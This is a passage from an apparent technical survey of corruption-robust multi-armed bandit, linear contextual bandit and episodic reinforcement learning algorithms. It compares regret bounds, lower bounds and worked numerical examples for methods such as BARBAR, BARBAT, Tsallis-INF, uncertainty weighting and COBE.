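| 6 | 108 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 4 |
| 7 | 104 | 4,096 | 209 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 102 | 16,384 | 102 | 16,384 |

On honest data, the learner's pulls of A settle near λ/Δ² = 100λ per epoch, while its pulls of B quadruple each epoch. To make A look better, the adversary had to lower B's rewards in all 374λ rounds of epoch 5, which used about 224λ units of corruption. The learner then pulls A 1,024λ times in epoch 6. It still pulls B about 4λ times, which is enough to show that B is better, and by epoch 8 the pull counts match those on honest data. The attack adds about 102λ to the learner's regret.

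Gupta and colleagues' proof follows the same pattern. The random draws in step 2 spread the adversary's changes evenly, so C units of corruption in an epoch of N rounds can move any arm's average by only about 2C/N, even if the learner rarely pulls that arm. (This holds only against a weak adversary, since a strong one can wait for the rare pulls.) The effect on the estimated gaps shrinks at least eightfold with each later epoch. The number of pulls that a wrong estimate can cause grows only fourfold, so the damage at least halves each time. In total, each unit of corruption costs a constant amount for each arm. With probability 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

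K·C + Σ (log T/Δᵢ) · log(K log T/δ).

The bound has one more logarithmic factor than the clean rate, and BARBAR does not need to know C.

For arms with very small gaps, the worst-case rate of about √(KT) from the background section can replace the clean part of the bound. With K = 10 and T = 1,000,000, this rate is about 3,160, and the corruption term KC reaches the same size at C = 316. Corruption up to that amount at most doubles the bound. The amount that BARBAR can tolerate in this sense grows as √(T/K). A budget of 316 is 0.03% of the rounds, but it is more than twice what the adversary needed to make arm elimination fail.

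These figures leave out constants, and BARBAR's are large. For two arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, λ is about 10,600. The first three epochs would take about 445,000 rounds, and the run would end during the fourth, with the learner still pulling both arms equally often. Its regret in the running example would be about 50,000, even on clean data. The guarantee describes how regret grows as T increases. To be useful in a run of this length, BARBAR would need a much smaller λ than the proof requires.

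### Why some loss is unavoidable

No learner can avoid a loss proportional to C. The previous section described two arms, one always giving 0 and the other always 1, whose rewards an adversary swapped at random. Lykouris and colleagues use a similar pair with a simpler attack. The adversary makes the arms look identical for the first C rounds, for example by making both give 0, which uses one unit of corruption per round. If each arm is equally likely to be the good one, any learner loses an average of C/2 in true reward over those rounds, even if it knows C and exactly what the adversary is doing.

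A smaller gap does not reduce the learner's loss either. To hide a gap of 0.1, the adversary only has to corrupt rewards by 0.1 per round, so a budget of 1,000 lasts for 10,000 rounds. The learner loses 0.05 per round on average, or 500 in total, which is again C/2. A budget of ΔT would let the adversary hide the gap for the whole run, which a later section examines.

Lykouris and colleagues also prove a lower bound for regret on observed rewards, which applies to learners whose clean regret is at most of order log(T)/Δ. Such a learner can pull an arm that looks inferior only about log(T)/Δ² times, so the run must contain a long stretch in which it hardly pulls that arm. The adversary corrupts the rounds before this stretch so that the best arm looks inferior, and then stops. With constant probability, the learner does not detect the change until it has lost an amount proportional to C.

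### Removing the factor K

The corruption term in BARBAR's bound is K times the lower bound. A better proof could not remove this factor, because Gupta and colleagues describe a case in which BARBAR loses that much. One of the K arms always gives a reward of 1 and the rest always give 0. The adversary makes the good arm look worthless for one whole epoch of N rounds, for a total corruption of C = N. All the arms now look equally good, so in the next epoch the learner pulls each of them about 4N times. With ten arms, that epoch lasts about 40N rounds, and the learner loses about 36N in reward by pulling the nine worthless arms.

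They also found several cases in which the factor K disappears. If the learner knows C, for example, it can lengthen each epoch of arm elimination to at least C rounds by giving the extra pulls to the arm that looks best. This dilutes the corruption without adding many pulls of inferior arms, so the regret is about C plus the clean rate. They left open whether a learner that does not know C could do the same.

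*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) showed that it can. In BARBAR, the adversary can lengthen an epoch by making many arms look good in the previous one. The paper's algorithm, BARBAT, prevents this by fixing the length of epoch m in advance at about Kλ·4^(m−1) rounds, the most that BARBAR could need. The arm with the highest average in the previous epoch gets all the rounds that remain after the other arms' planned pulls, which are the same as in BARBAR. Each epoch is then between 4 and 14/3 times as long as the one before, whatever the adversary does. In the ten-arm example, the epoch after the attack can add at most about 4.7 times C to the regret, instead of 36 times.

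Giving so many rounds to the apparent leader is risky, because the leader may be a bad arm that got lucky. Hu and Chen therefore make the allowed probability of error smaller in each epoch, roughly in proportion to the epoch's length. This also means that BARBAT does not need to know T. Its expected regret is at most of order

C + Σ log(T)·log(KT)/Δₖ + K·log(1/Δ)·log(K/Δ)/Δ,

where Δ is the smallest gap. The last term does not grow with T, but it is not always small. With ten arms, one gap of 0.01 and eight gaps of 0.5, it comes to about 32,000, compared with about 26,000 for the middle term at a million rounds.

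Ghaffari and colleagues removed the factor K at about the same time, also with fixed epoch lengths. Hu and Chen give the regret of that algorithm as C + K·log²(T)/Δ, a formula that uses the smallest gap for every arm. In the same example, this is about 190,000.

### Follow-the-regularized-leader

Another family of algorithms grew out of methods designed for entirely adversarial rewards. In each round, follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) chooses the probabilities of pulling each arm to minimize the estimated total loss so far under those probabilities (a loss is 1 minus a reward) plus a penalty on uneven probabilities. The penalty keeps every probability above zero, so like BARBAR, FTRL never drops an arm for good. The estimate usually weights each observed loss by the inverse of the pull's probability, and Di and Gu describe how a strong adversary can exploit this weighting.

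A well-known member of the family is Tsallis-INF, by Zimmert and Seldin. It has regret of order √(KT) on fully adversarial rewards and Σ log(T)/Δᵢ on clean ones, without knowing which it faces. Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds*, report that when an adversary corrupts part of the rewards, its regret is of order

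R + √(C·R),

where R is the clean rate. They note that a clean rate proved with the same method typically leads to a bound of this form. The form also appears in recent work on MDPs, such as *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026).

The FTRL bound applies to regret on observed rewards, while the lower bound applies to regret on true rewards. The two are therefore consistent even though the FTRL bound is smaller than C/2 when C is much larger than R. In the two-arm example, the observed regret over the first C rounds is zero.

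The proof makes the relation between the two explicit. Q denotes the expected regret on true rewards, and we ignore constants. The argument has two parts.

- The analysis of the algorithm shows that observed regret is at most √(R·Q). When the learner seldom pulls inferior arms, Q is small, and this bound is small too.
- As the previous section showed, true and observed regret differ by at most 2C, so Q is at most the observed regret plus 2C.

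Putting the first inequality into the second gives Q ≤ √(R·Q) + 2C, so Q ≤ R + 4C. The observed regret is then at most √(R·(R + 4C)) ≤ R + 2√(C·R). The same algorithm therefore has true regret of order R + C, as the lower bound requires, and observed regret of order R + √(C·R). Hu and Chen use the same kind of conversion to compare the two families of algorithms.

The other lower bound of Lykouris and colleagues is compatible with the FTRL bound, even though it concerns observed rewards and Tsallis-INF has logarithmic regret on clean data. Under the lower bound, a learner loses on the order of C with constant probability, that is, in a fixed share of runs. The FTRL bound concerns the average over all runs, compared with one fixed arm, so large losses in some runs can be offset by runs in which the learner does better than that arm. Lykouris and colleagues warn that averages of this kind can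 hide bad runs. The R + √(C·R) bound is therefore less reassuring than it looks for someone who will run the learner only once.

The algorithm of Ito and colleagues makes R smaller when rewards vary little. Suppose there are only two advertisements, and 2% of viewers click on one and 1% on the other. The gap Δ is 0.01, so 1/Δ is 100. The variance of the weaker advertisement's reward is about 0.01, compared with a maximum of 0.25. The coefficient of log T is about 9 in their bound and about 156 in the bound for the better of two versions of Tsallis-INF. This comparison assumes a single best arm. A smaller R also reduces √(C·R), but it does not reduce the loss of order C on true rewards.

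### The best current bounds

For K-armed bandits and a weak adversary, the best bound on expected true regret is of order

C + Σ log(T)/Δᵢ.

Hu and Chen list two FTRL methods that achieve this bound, Tsallis-INF and an algorithm by Jin and colleagues. Neither needs C as an input. Up to constants, the bound's two terms match the lower bound of C/2 and the logarithmic lower bound for clean data. When the gaps may be arbitrarily small, the clean term becomes √(KT). With K = 10 and T = 1,000,000, the corruption term then equals the clean term when C is about 3,160 instead of 316.

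The next table shows the bounds for a million rounds with ten arms, nine of which have a gap of 0.1. It omits constants, all logarithmic factors after the first, and BARBAT's last term. Always pulling an inferior arm would give a regret of 100,000.

| Learner | Must know C | Bound on true regret | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination with wider intervals (Lykouris and colleagues) | Yes | (K − 1)C + Σ log(T)/Δᵢ | 2,100 | 10,200 |
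| Multi-layer race (Lykouris and colleagues) | No | Σ (KC + log T)/Δᵢ | 91,200 | over 100,000 |
| BARBAR (Gupta and colleagues) | No | KC + Σ log(T)/Δᵢ | 2,200 | 11,200 |
| BARBAT (Hu and Chen) | No | C + Σ log(T)/Δᵢ | 1,300 | 2,200 |
| FTRL (Tsallis-INF) | No | C + Σ log(T)/Δᵢ | 1,300 | 2,200 |

BARBAT's true bound has log²(T) where FTRL has log(T), and Hu and Chen call this the main thing left to improve. But BARBAT computes its probabilities once per epoch with simple arithmetic, while FTRL solves an optimization problem in every round. BARBAT also doesn't assume a single best arm. Tsallis-INF's bound requires that assumption, though Jin and colleagues' bound does not.

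The additive form is also used beyond K-armed bandits. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) calls it the standard benchmark for corruption-robust algorithms. For linear contextual bandits, He and colleagues achieve regret of d√T + dC even against a strong adversary. They use uncertainty weighting, which gives less weight to rewards from actions the learner knows little about.

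## When the amount of corruption is unknown

The K-armed learners that adapt to an unknown amount of corruption rely on a weak adversary. For linear contextual bandits, He and colleagues achieve a bound of d√T + dC against a strong adversary, but only if the learner knows C or an upper limit on it. A learner can match this bound without knowing C if the adversary is weak, but no algorithm can do so against a strong one.

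### How a single false reward does damage

OFUL, the standard algorithm from the background section, keeps a record of the directions in which it has data. The record is a matrix,

V = λI + Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where xᵢ is the feature vector of the action in round i and λ is the penalty on large weights. The uncertainty of an action with features x is then

u(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x).

OFUL adds β·u(x) to the predicted reward of each action, where β is the radius of its confidence region, and picks the action with the highest sum.

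In the simplest case, each action has its own separate feature, and its uncertainty after n pulls is 1/√(λ + n). With λ = 1, this is 0.5 after 3 pulls and 0.01 after 9,999. If the adversary adds 1 to the next reward, the estimate moves by 0.2 for the action with 3 pulls and by 0.0001 for the action with 9,999. In the units OFUL uses for β, changing an action's reward by c moves the estimate by at most |c|·u(x), so a false reward does the most harm in a direction the learner has rarely seen.

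A learner that weights all rewards equally has to allow for the worst case, in which all the corruption falls on actions it is very uncertain about. This increases its confidence radius β from about √d to about √d + C. Regret is at most of order β times the sum of the uncertainties over all rounds, and this sum is at most about √(dT), so the larger radius adds about C√(dT) to the regret bound. With d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and C = 100, the added term is about 316,000, while the rate without corruption, d√T, is 10,000.

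### Uncertainty weighting

He and colleagues keep OFUL's optimism but give each observation a weight in the regression:

w = min{1, α/u(x)},

where α is a threshold that the designer sets. Observations of well-known actions count in full. An observation of an action whose uncertainty is ten times the threshold counts for a tenth. This is the reverse of weighting by inverse sampling probability. The weight depends only on the action and on past actions, so the adversary cannot raise the weight of a false reward by choosing its value cleverly.

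With the weights, a corruption of size c moves the estimate by at most |c|·w·u(x). The formula for w keeps w·u(x) at or below α, so a total corruption of C moves the estimate by at most αC. He et al. set α to about √d/C. The corruption then adds about √d to the radius β, about as much as the random noise does, so β no longer depends on C.

Learning is slower because the learner gives less weight to honest rewards too. In the example above, α is 0.032, so the first observation in a new direction counts for about 3% of a full one. Observations reach full weight only when the learner has the equivalent of about 1,000 full observations in that direction. The proof measures this slowdown by splitting the rounds into two groups.

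- In rounds with full weight, the usual analysis applies. The uncertainties add up to at most √(dT), and multiplying by the radius √d gives d√T.
- In the other rounds, w·u = α, so u = w·u²/α. A standard result limits the sum of w·u² to about d, whatever actions the learner takes. The uncertainties therefore add up to at most d/α = √d·C, and multiplying by √d gives dC.

The total is about d√T + dC, or 11,000 in the example. If every inferior action has a gap of at least Δ, He and colleagues also obtain d²/Δ + dC.

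The factor d in front of C is unavoidable against a strong adversary. He and colleagues cite a lower bound of this order by Bogunovic and colleagues, which holds even when the learner is given C. For example, suppose there are d unrelated actions, one of which has a higher mean reward than the rest. The adversary can make that action look like the others whenever the learner pulls it, and its budget lasts for a number of such pulls proportional to C. Any action could be the disguised one, so the learner has to pull each of them about that often. A weak adversary would have to corrupt that action's reward in every round, so its budget would last for only about C rounds in total.

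### Adapting to unknown C against a weak adversary

*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) introduced COBE, which runs several copies of a learner that takes C as an input, each with a different guess for C. Suppose the copies use uncertainty weighting with d = 10 and T = 1,000,000. Ignoring constants, COBE needs eleven copies, with guesses that double from 1,024 to 1,048,576. Guesses below √T = 1,000 would gain nothing, since dC is then smaller than d√T.

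COBE works as follows.

1. In each round, draw one copy at random. The copy with the smallest guess runs in about half of the rounds, the next in a quarter, the next in an eighth, and so on.
2. Let that copy choose the action and learn from the reward.
3. Divide each copy's total reward by its probability of running, which estimates what it would have earned by running in every round.
4. If a copy with a smaller guess falls behind one with a larger guess by more than chance and the copies' own regret bounds can explain, drop the smallest guess and start again with the rest.

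Suppose C is 8,000. The copy with guess 8,192 runs with probability 1/16 in each round. A weak adversary has to fix its corruption before the draw, so only about 500 units reach this copy. The copy can therefore plan for 512 units instead of 8,192, which keeps its overhead small. The same holds for every copy, because each guess multiplied by its probability is about 512. Corruption may mislead the copies with guesses of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096, but the test detects them if they earn much less than the others, and their wrong guesses do no harm if they earn as much.

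COBE's regret exceeds that of a learner that knows the amount of corruption C by only logarithmic factors. Wei and colleagues used it to obtain a regret bound of d^4.5·√T + d⁴C for linear contextual bandits, but their base learner takes too long to compute. With ten features and a million rounds, the first term is above 31 million, so the bound is uninformative. As He and colleagues point out, their own algorithm can serve as the base learner, which gives d√T + dC with C unknown. For problems without contexts, a more elaborate version of COBE replaces √T with 1/Δ when the gap Δ is wide, and still adds only a multiple of C.

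COBE fails against a strong adversary for the same reason as the slower copies in Lykouris and colleagues' algorithm. The action can reveal which copy chose it, so the adversary may direct all 8,000 units of corruption at the copy set to tolerate 512.

### Two arms in two worlds

No better algorithm could fix this, as an example with two arms shows. Every reward is 0 or 1, and T is one million. Arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 in both of two possible worlds. Arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.25 in the first world and 0.75 in the second. The learner is not told which world it is in.

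1. The learner does well on clean data. Suppose its expected regret is at most 1,000 in the first world. Each pull of B costs it 0.25 there, so it pulls B at most 4,000 times on average.
2. In the second world, the adversary makes B look bad. Whenever the learner pulls B and the reward is 1, the adversary changes it to 0 with probability 2/3. B's observed average falls from 0.75 to 0.25.
3. The learner now sees the same distribution of rewards as in the first world, so it behaves in the same way and pulls B at most 4,000 times on average.
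4. The adversary acts only when the learner pulls B. Each pull uses 0.5 units of corruption on average, so the expected total is at most 2,000.
5. B is the better arm in this world. The learner pulls A at least 996,000 times on average and loses 0.25 each time, which adds up to at least 249,000.

If regret were bounded by the clean regret plus a multiple of C, the loss here would be at most about 3,000, up to constants. Step 4 limits only the average corruption, but a hard limit on each run would change little. If the adversary stops after 4,000 units of corruption, it reaches that limit in at most half of all runs, and the learner's expected loss is still at least 124,000.

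Step 4 fails against a weak adversary, which must lower B's reward before the learner chooses an arm. This uses 0.5 units per round, or 500,000 over the run. With 4,000 units, the adversary can keep up the imitation for only 8,000 rounds. If the learner spreads 4,000 pulls of B evenly over the run, only about 32 fall in those rounds.

A learner that knows C can avoid this problem by giving up step 1. To protect itself against 4,000 units of corruption, it must keep pulling B for more than 8,000 rounds in the first world, where B is the worse arm, and lose at least 2,000 units of reward. In this example, a learner protected against C units of corruption loses about C/2 even when nobody corrupts anything. A learner that doesn't know C must decide how much of this loss to accept before it can tell whether it needs the protection.

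Varied contexts can also remove the need for step 1. He and colleagues report that Bogunovic and colleagues proved a bound of order √(dT) + C, divided by a measure of how varied the contexts are, for a greedy learner that does not know C. The bound requires contexts so varied that always picking the best-looking action produces data in every direction, which lets the learner keep checking its estimates without extra exploration. Few applications can count on such contexts.

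### The general theorem

He et al. prove the same result for d features. If an algorithm's regret on uncorrupted problems is at most R, its regret is proportional to T on some problem with corruption of order R/d.

The proof uses d actions with unrelated rewards and no noise. In the first world, one action has reward 1/4 and the others have reward 1/8. Each pull of an inferior action adds 1/8 to the regret, so the learner makes at most 8R such pulls on average. The learner therefore pulls at least one of the d − 1 inferior actions at most 8R/(d − 1) times on average, and with probability at least 1/2 it pulls this action fewer than 16R/(d − 1) times. In the second world, this action has reward 3/8 and is the best, but the adversary lowers its reward to 1/8 at each of those pulls. The corruption is 1/4 per pull, so it totals less than 4R/(d − 1).

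With ten features, a million rounds and R = 10,000, the adversary needs about 4,400 units of corruption, an average of 0.0044 per round. With probability at least 1/2, the learner then loses at least 122,000. More features help the adversary because the learner has more actions to explore and pulls each one less often.

No learner can have worst-case clean regret below the order of d√T. The smallest R/d is therefore of order √T, so a learner with the best possible clean rate can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T only when the corruption C is at most about √T. The theorem does not rule out such a guarantee for C well above √T if the learner has a worse clean rate, such as regret of order T^0.75.

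### A preset tolerance

Since the learner cannot find out C, He and colleagues have the designer choose a tolerance C̄ in advance and run uncertainty weighting as if C = C̄. If the true corruption is at most C̄, regret is of order d√T + dC̄. If the corruption is larger, regret is only guaranteed to be at most a constant times T. The table gives the bounds for ten features and a million rounds, without constants and logarithmic factors.

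| Tolerance C̄ | Bound if C = 0 | Bound if C = 3,000 | Bound if C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,000 | none | none |
| 5,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | none |
| 20,000 | 210,000 | 210,000 | 210,000 |

Setting the tolerance C̄ to √T increases the regret bound by at most a constant factor, which makes it the natural default. A higher tolerance raises the bound even on clean data. By the theorem, this increase is unavoidable, because any learner that is safe against C̄ must have regret of order dC̄ on some clean problem. The tolerance method is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors.

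The learner need not fail as soon as the corruption C slightly exceeds the tolerance C̄. The corruption can move the estimate by up to √d·C/C̄, so the true weights may lie just outside the confidence region, and a careless adversary might do little harm. But once C is a large enough multiple of C̄, an adversary that makes the data look uncorrupted can raise the loss from order dC̄ to one proportional to T. After the learner stops trying the good action, the adversary needs almost no further corruption. The learner can't detect the problem, because everything it observes is consistent with no corruption.

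Di and colleagues apply the same weighting to preference labels, also with a preset estimate of the number of flips.

### Is a strong adversary realistic?

The impossibility result assumes an adversary that sees each choice before corrupting the feedback. This is ordinary in many applications, because people must see advertisements, films or answers before they can click on, rate or compare them. Di and colleagues argue that real adversaries often flip a label after seeing the options the learner selected, and they criticize earlier work for assuming otherwise. The imitation attack is also simple. The adversary follows one fixed rule, turning two thirds of B's successes into failures, and does not need to know the learner's algorithm or its clean regret.

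The assumption that the adversary can tamper with every reward is more doubtful. If a site assigns visitors at random, a fraudster who controls 1% of them can tamper with only about 1% of B's pulls. This shifts B's observed average by at most about 0.01, far short of the 0.5 that the attack needs. The assumption is more realistic when one party handles all the feedback on some option, such as a merchant who reports his own sales or a contractor who labels all the examples on one topic.

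The result does not require a hostile party either. Suppose a logging fault loses two thirds of the clicks on articles of type B. The fault is present in every round but alters a record only when the site shows such an article, so it acts like the adversary in the second world. C is at most 2,000 on average under the strong count, but 500,000 under the weak count. COBE's guarantee still holds, but it allows a regret of 500,000 or more, which is too large to be useful. A bound for weak adversaries is thus informative when the tampering does not depend on the learner's choices, for instance when someone posts a batch of fake reviews on one evening.

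### Linear bandits in 2026

Results from 2026 extend these guarantees to harder problems, and they all respect the limit on unknown C.

Di and Gu study a setting where an adversary can change the true reward vector every round and a strong adversary also corrupts the observed rewards. The learner competes with the best fixed action on true rewards. The corruption can't be treated as part of the changing reward vector, because it depends on the action drawn and doesn't count toward the regret. Instead of inverse-probability weights, Di and Gu use a radius for each action that never decreases and limits how far one observation can move the estimates. Their regret bound is √(dT·log K) + dC for K actions and d√T + dC for general action sets, where C is the amount of corruption. The first term of the earlier bound by Liu and colleagues was √(d³T). With ten features and a million rounds, that term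 is about 31,600, compared with 10,000 for d√T. The learner must know C, and the method for general action sets is impractical because it needs a number of actions exponential in d. A constant reward vector is a special case of this setting, so the theorem of He and colleagues rules out the same bound for a learner that doesn't know C.

Uncertainty weighting assumes noise that rarely takes extreme values. Financial returns and some measures of user activity break this assumption. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* requires only that the average of |noise|^(1+p) is finite for some p between 0 and 1. With p = 1 this means finite variance, and smaller values allow infinite variance. The learner uses the Huber loss, which treats small prediction errors like ordinary regression but lets large ones count only in proportion to their size.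 It also scales the errors down when the action is uncertain, which has the same effect as the weights of He and colleagues. When the noise level is constant, regret is of order

d·T^(1/(1+p)) + d·T^((1−p)/(2(1+p)))·C

for C of at least 1. For p = 1 this is again d√T + dC. For p = 0.5 and a million rounds, the first term rises from 10,000 to 100,000 with ten features, and each unit of corruption adds 100 instead of 10. Heavy-tailed noise thus makes corruption more expensive, presumably because a false reward is harder to distinguish from an honest extreme one.

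The paper describes its method as needing no prior knowledge of the amount of corruption, C, but its bound for unknown C requires the designer to supply an upper limit C̄ ≥ C and contains C̄ in place of C. The designer must therefore still preset a tolerance. The experiments are small, with ten features, 5,000 rounds and ten runs. The adversary reverses the sign of the average reward from the start until it has used 100 units of corruption. Under noise with infinite variance, the new algorithm's regret grew more slowly than T, while that of an earlier corruption-robust algorithm grew almost in proportion to T even without corruption. The adversary uses all its corruption early and without disguise, so the experiments don't test how the learner copes with imitation.

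Another approach for a weak adversary and unknown C relies on regularity in how the action sets are generated. *Contexts can be Cheap* (2022) assumes that the sets are independent draws from one distribution. The learner can then replace them with a single fixed set, where each element is the average of the best actions under a given weight vector. Buyukkalayci and colleagues extend this to action sets that follow a Markov chain, as when a sensor network tracks a moving vehicle. The chain's dependence on its starting state must fade quickly, and the learner delays its updates to allow for this. If the rate at which this dependence fades is treated as a constant, their regret bound is d√T + d^(3/2)·C.

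*Contexts can be Cheap* compares this bound with the d^4.5·√T + d⁴C of Wei and colleagues, and the improvement is large. But COBE with uncertainty weighting already gives d√T + dC for weak adversaries, without any assumption about how the contexts arise. The benefit of the reduction is instead that, as the paper points out, any better algorithm for a fixed action set that meets the same conditions would immediately improve the contextual bound.

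The next table compares the bounds on true regret, omitting logarithmic factors. In the rows for weak adversaries, C is the weak count, which is the larger of the two.

| Method | Adversary | What the learner needs | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty weighting (He and colleagues) | Strong | C | d√T + dC |
| Uncertainty weighting, preset tolerance (He and colleagues) | Strong | C̄ ≥ C | d√T + dC̄ |
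| COBE with uncertainty weighting (Wei and colleagues; He and colleagues) | Weak | Neither | d√T + dC |
| Changing reward vectors (Di and Gu) | Strong | C | d√T + dC |
| Heavy-tailed noise (*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*) | Strong | C̄ ≥ C | d·T^(1/(1+p)) + d·T^((1−p)/(2(1+p)))·C̄ |
| Markovian contexts (Buyukkalayci and colleagues) | Weak | Fast mixing | d√T + d^(3/2)·C |

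A learner can, however, adapt to unknown C when regret is measured on observed rewards. Zhao and Tan (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, study corruption that shifts the whole reward vector, so that each action's reward changes by a linear function of its features. As in the K-armed case, corruption then adds a term that grows with √C to the regret of follow-the-regularized-leader, which does not need to know C. Zhao and Tan examine the factor that multiplies √C.

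On clean data, the smallest gap Δ can overstate the difficulty of a linear problem. Two actions may have almost the same reward, but a third can reveal which is better, and the regret needed to gather this information can stay constant as Δ shrinks to zero. The corruption term can still grow. Zhao and Tan construct finite problems where the regret needed on clean data is constant, but for large enough C and T every learner has regret of at least order min{√T, √(C/Δ)} under corruption. With T = 1,000,000, C = 1,000 and Δ = 0.01, this expression is about 316, ten times √C. The third action does not help here because the adversary can hide a small gap with small changes, which its budget lets it repeat for many rounds.

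Even a bound proportional to √C can fail when there are infinitely many actions. Zhao and Tan prove upper bounds of order √C, up to a logarithmic factor, for problems that they call sharp, where an action's gap is at least proportional to its distance from the best action. This holds when the best action is at a corner of a polygon, but not on a circle, where an action at a small distance s from the best one has a gap of only about s²/2. For one fixed two-dimensional problem that is not sharp, they show that every learner has regret of at least order min{C^(4/3)/T^(1/3), T^(1/3)}. At C = √T this lower bound is of order C^(2/3), which is 100 for a million rounds, while √C is about 32.

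## Corrupted rewards in sequential decisions and in fixed datasets

In a bandit, a false reward misleads the learner about one action and any others with similar features. In a Markov decision process (MDP), it also misleads the learner about every action that leads there. The learner works out values from the last step of an episode back to the first, using the Bellman equation:

Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · Vₕ₊₁(s′).

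Qₕ(s, a) is the total expected reward from step h onwards if the learner takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′, and Vₕ₊₁(s′) is the highest Q-value in s′ at step h + 1.

Suppose an adversary makes the best action in some state at step 8 look 0.5 better than it is. An action at step 7 that always leads to this state then looks 0.5 better too, and the error can carry back to the start of the episode. The learner may spend many whole episodes on a route because of corrupted rewards near its end.

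### False rewards and false transitions

An adversary can also change where an action leads. Suppose an episode has ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1. A false reward changes the recorded outcome by at most 1. A false transition at the first step can send the learner to a state where it earns nothing for the other nine steps, which changes the outcome by up to 9. If ten of the learner's 100 records of an action are false, the action's estimated value moves by up to 0.1 with false rewards and up to 0.9 with false transitions.

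Arbitrary rewards alone do limited damage if regret is computed on observed rewards. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) cites an algorithm whose regret is then of order HS√(AT), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. It also cites a lower bound of order min{T, √(2^H·T)} when the transitions are arbitrary as well. For a million episodes, this bound is 32,000 when H = 10 and reaches the maximum, T, when H = 20. Useful guarantees therefore have to assume that the corruption of transitions is limited.

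Corruption also interferes with exploration. The bandit defenses that pick at random among the remaining arms do badly in MDPs, even on clean data. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) proves that the regret of naive elimination can grow exponentially with H. For example, a lock might have 20 steps with two actions each, where every wrong action leads to a dead end and only the final state gives a reward. A learner that chooses at random reaches the reward about once in a million episodes, and until then it has no evidence for eliminating any action. Optimistic learners solve such problems by heading for states they know little about, but they are easy to mislead, because an adversary that diverts one at step 1 also determines where it collects data for the rest of the episode.

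### The first guarantee

Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues gave the first bound for corrupted rewards and transitions when the learner sees only the outcomes of its own actions. Before each episode, the adversary sees the learner's probability of choosing each policy, but not which policy is drawn. It may then corrupt the episode by replacing every reward and transition probability. The learner does not know C, the number of corrupted episodes.

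Their algorithm combines optimism with the multi-layer race from the section on bandits. It has about log T layers, and layer ℓ is meant to withstand about 2^ℓ corrupted episodes.

1. Before each episode, the most tolerant layer computes an upper and a lower limit on the value of every action in every state. It does this once from all the data and once from its own share, and keeps the tighter limits. With all the data, it widens the limits by about 2^ℓ·H²/N to allow for corruption, where N is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state.
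2. The layer plans to take the action with the highest upper limit in each state. It strikes out any action whose upper limit is below another action's lower limit and passes the remaining actions to the next layer, which repeats the procedure.
3. The learner begins the episode with the plan of the least tolerant layer. At each step it may switch, with a small probability, to a more tolerant layer, whose plan it then follows.
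4. After the episode, the learner adds the data to the share of the layer it ended in.

Each strike in step 2 lasts only one episode, so a mistaken strike is not permanent. An episode ends in layer ℓ with probability below about 2^(−ℓ), so the tolerant layers receive hardly any corruption, as in the bandit version.

Bandits do not need the switching in step 3. Suppose false data leads the fast layers to choose left at the first step, while a tolerant layer would choose right. If the tolerant layer only ever ran its own policy from the start of each episode, it would have no data on the states to the left and could not correct the fast layers' mistakes there. Switching layers mid-episode provides that data.

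Leaving out logarithms and powers of H, the regret is at most of order

(1 + C) · (√(SAT) + SA(C + S)).

On clean data this is close to the best possible rate. A smaller term that depends on the gaps can replace √(SAT) when the inferior actions are clearly worse. But C multiplies the whole bound, as in the multi-layer race for bandits. Corrupting C episodes can force any learner to incur regret on the order of CH, because at each step the adversary can set the reward to zero for every action except the one the learner is least likely to choose.

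### From multiplication to addition

Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the multiplication by C with an added term. They treat each complete policy as one arm of BARBAR, the bandit algorithm that never drops an arm for good. With ten states, two actions and ten steps there are 2^100 policies, about 10^30, so the learner cannot try each one. Instead, a subroutine uses the same episodes to estimate the values of many policies at once. The number of episodes it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, which is 69 here, but the computation remains impractical.

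Chen and colleagues measure corruption by its size, with Cᵣ for rewards and Cₚ for transitions. If the adversary acts before it sees the learner's policy for the episode, the regret is at most of order

√T + (1 + Cₚ)(Cₚ + Cᵣ),

leaving out S, A and H. If it acts after seeing the policy and even each action, the bound is √T + (Cₚ + Cᵣ)². The first bound shows that transitions cause most of the difficulty. Reward corruption of 500 adds 500 to it, while transition corruption of 500 adds about 250,000.

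Wei and colleagues reduced the dependence on C from quadratic to linear. They modify UCBVI, the standard optimistic algorithm, by widening its confidence bounds on values to allow for a given amount of corruption. If the learner knows C, the regret is of order √(SAT) + S²A + SA·C, up to logarithms and powers of H. Against a weak adversary, their COBE method removes the need to know C. The resulting bound, √T + C, matches a lower bound that they credit to Wu and colleagues. If the starting state is fixed and a single policy is better than all others by at least Δ, 1/Δ can replace √T when it is smaller.

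The table compares the bounds for a million episodes, leaving out S, A, H and logarithms. Total reward per episode is at most 1, so no learner can lose more than 1,000,000.

| Method | Adversary | Bound | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers (Lykouris and colleagues) | Weak | (1 + C)√T + C² | 11,100 | 111,000 | over 1,000,000 |
| Policies as arms (Chen and colleagues) | Strong | √T + C² | 1,100 | 11,000 | over 1,000,000 |
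| COBE with UCBVI (Wei and colleagues) | Weak | √T + C | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 |

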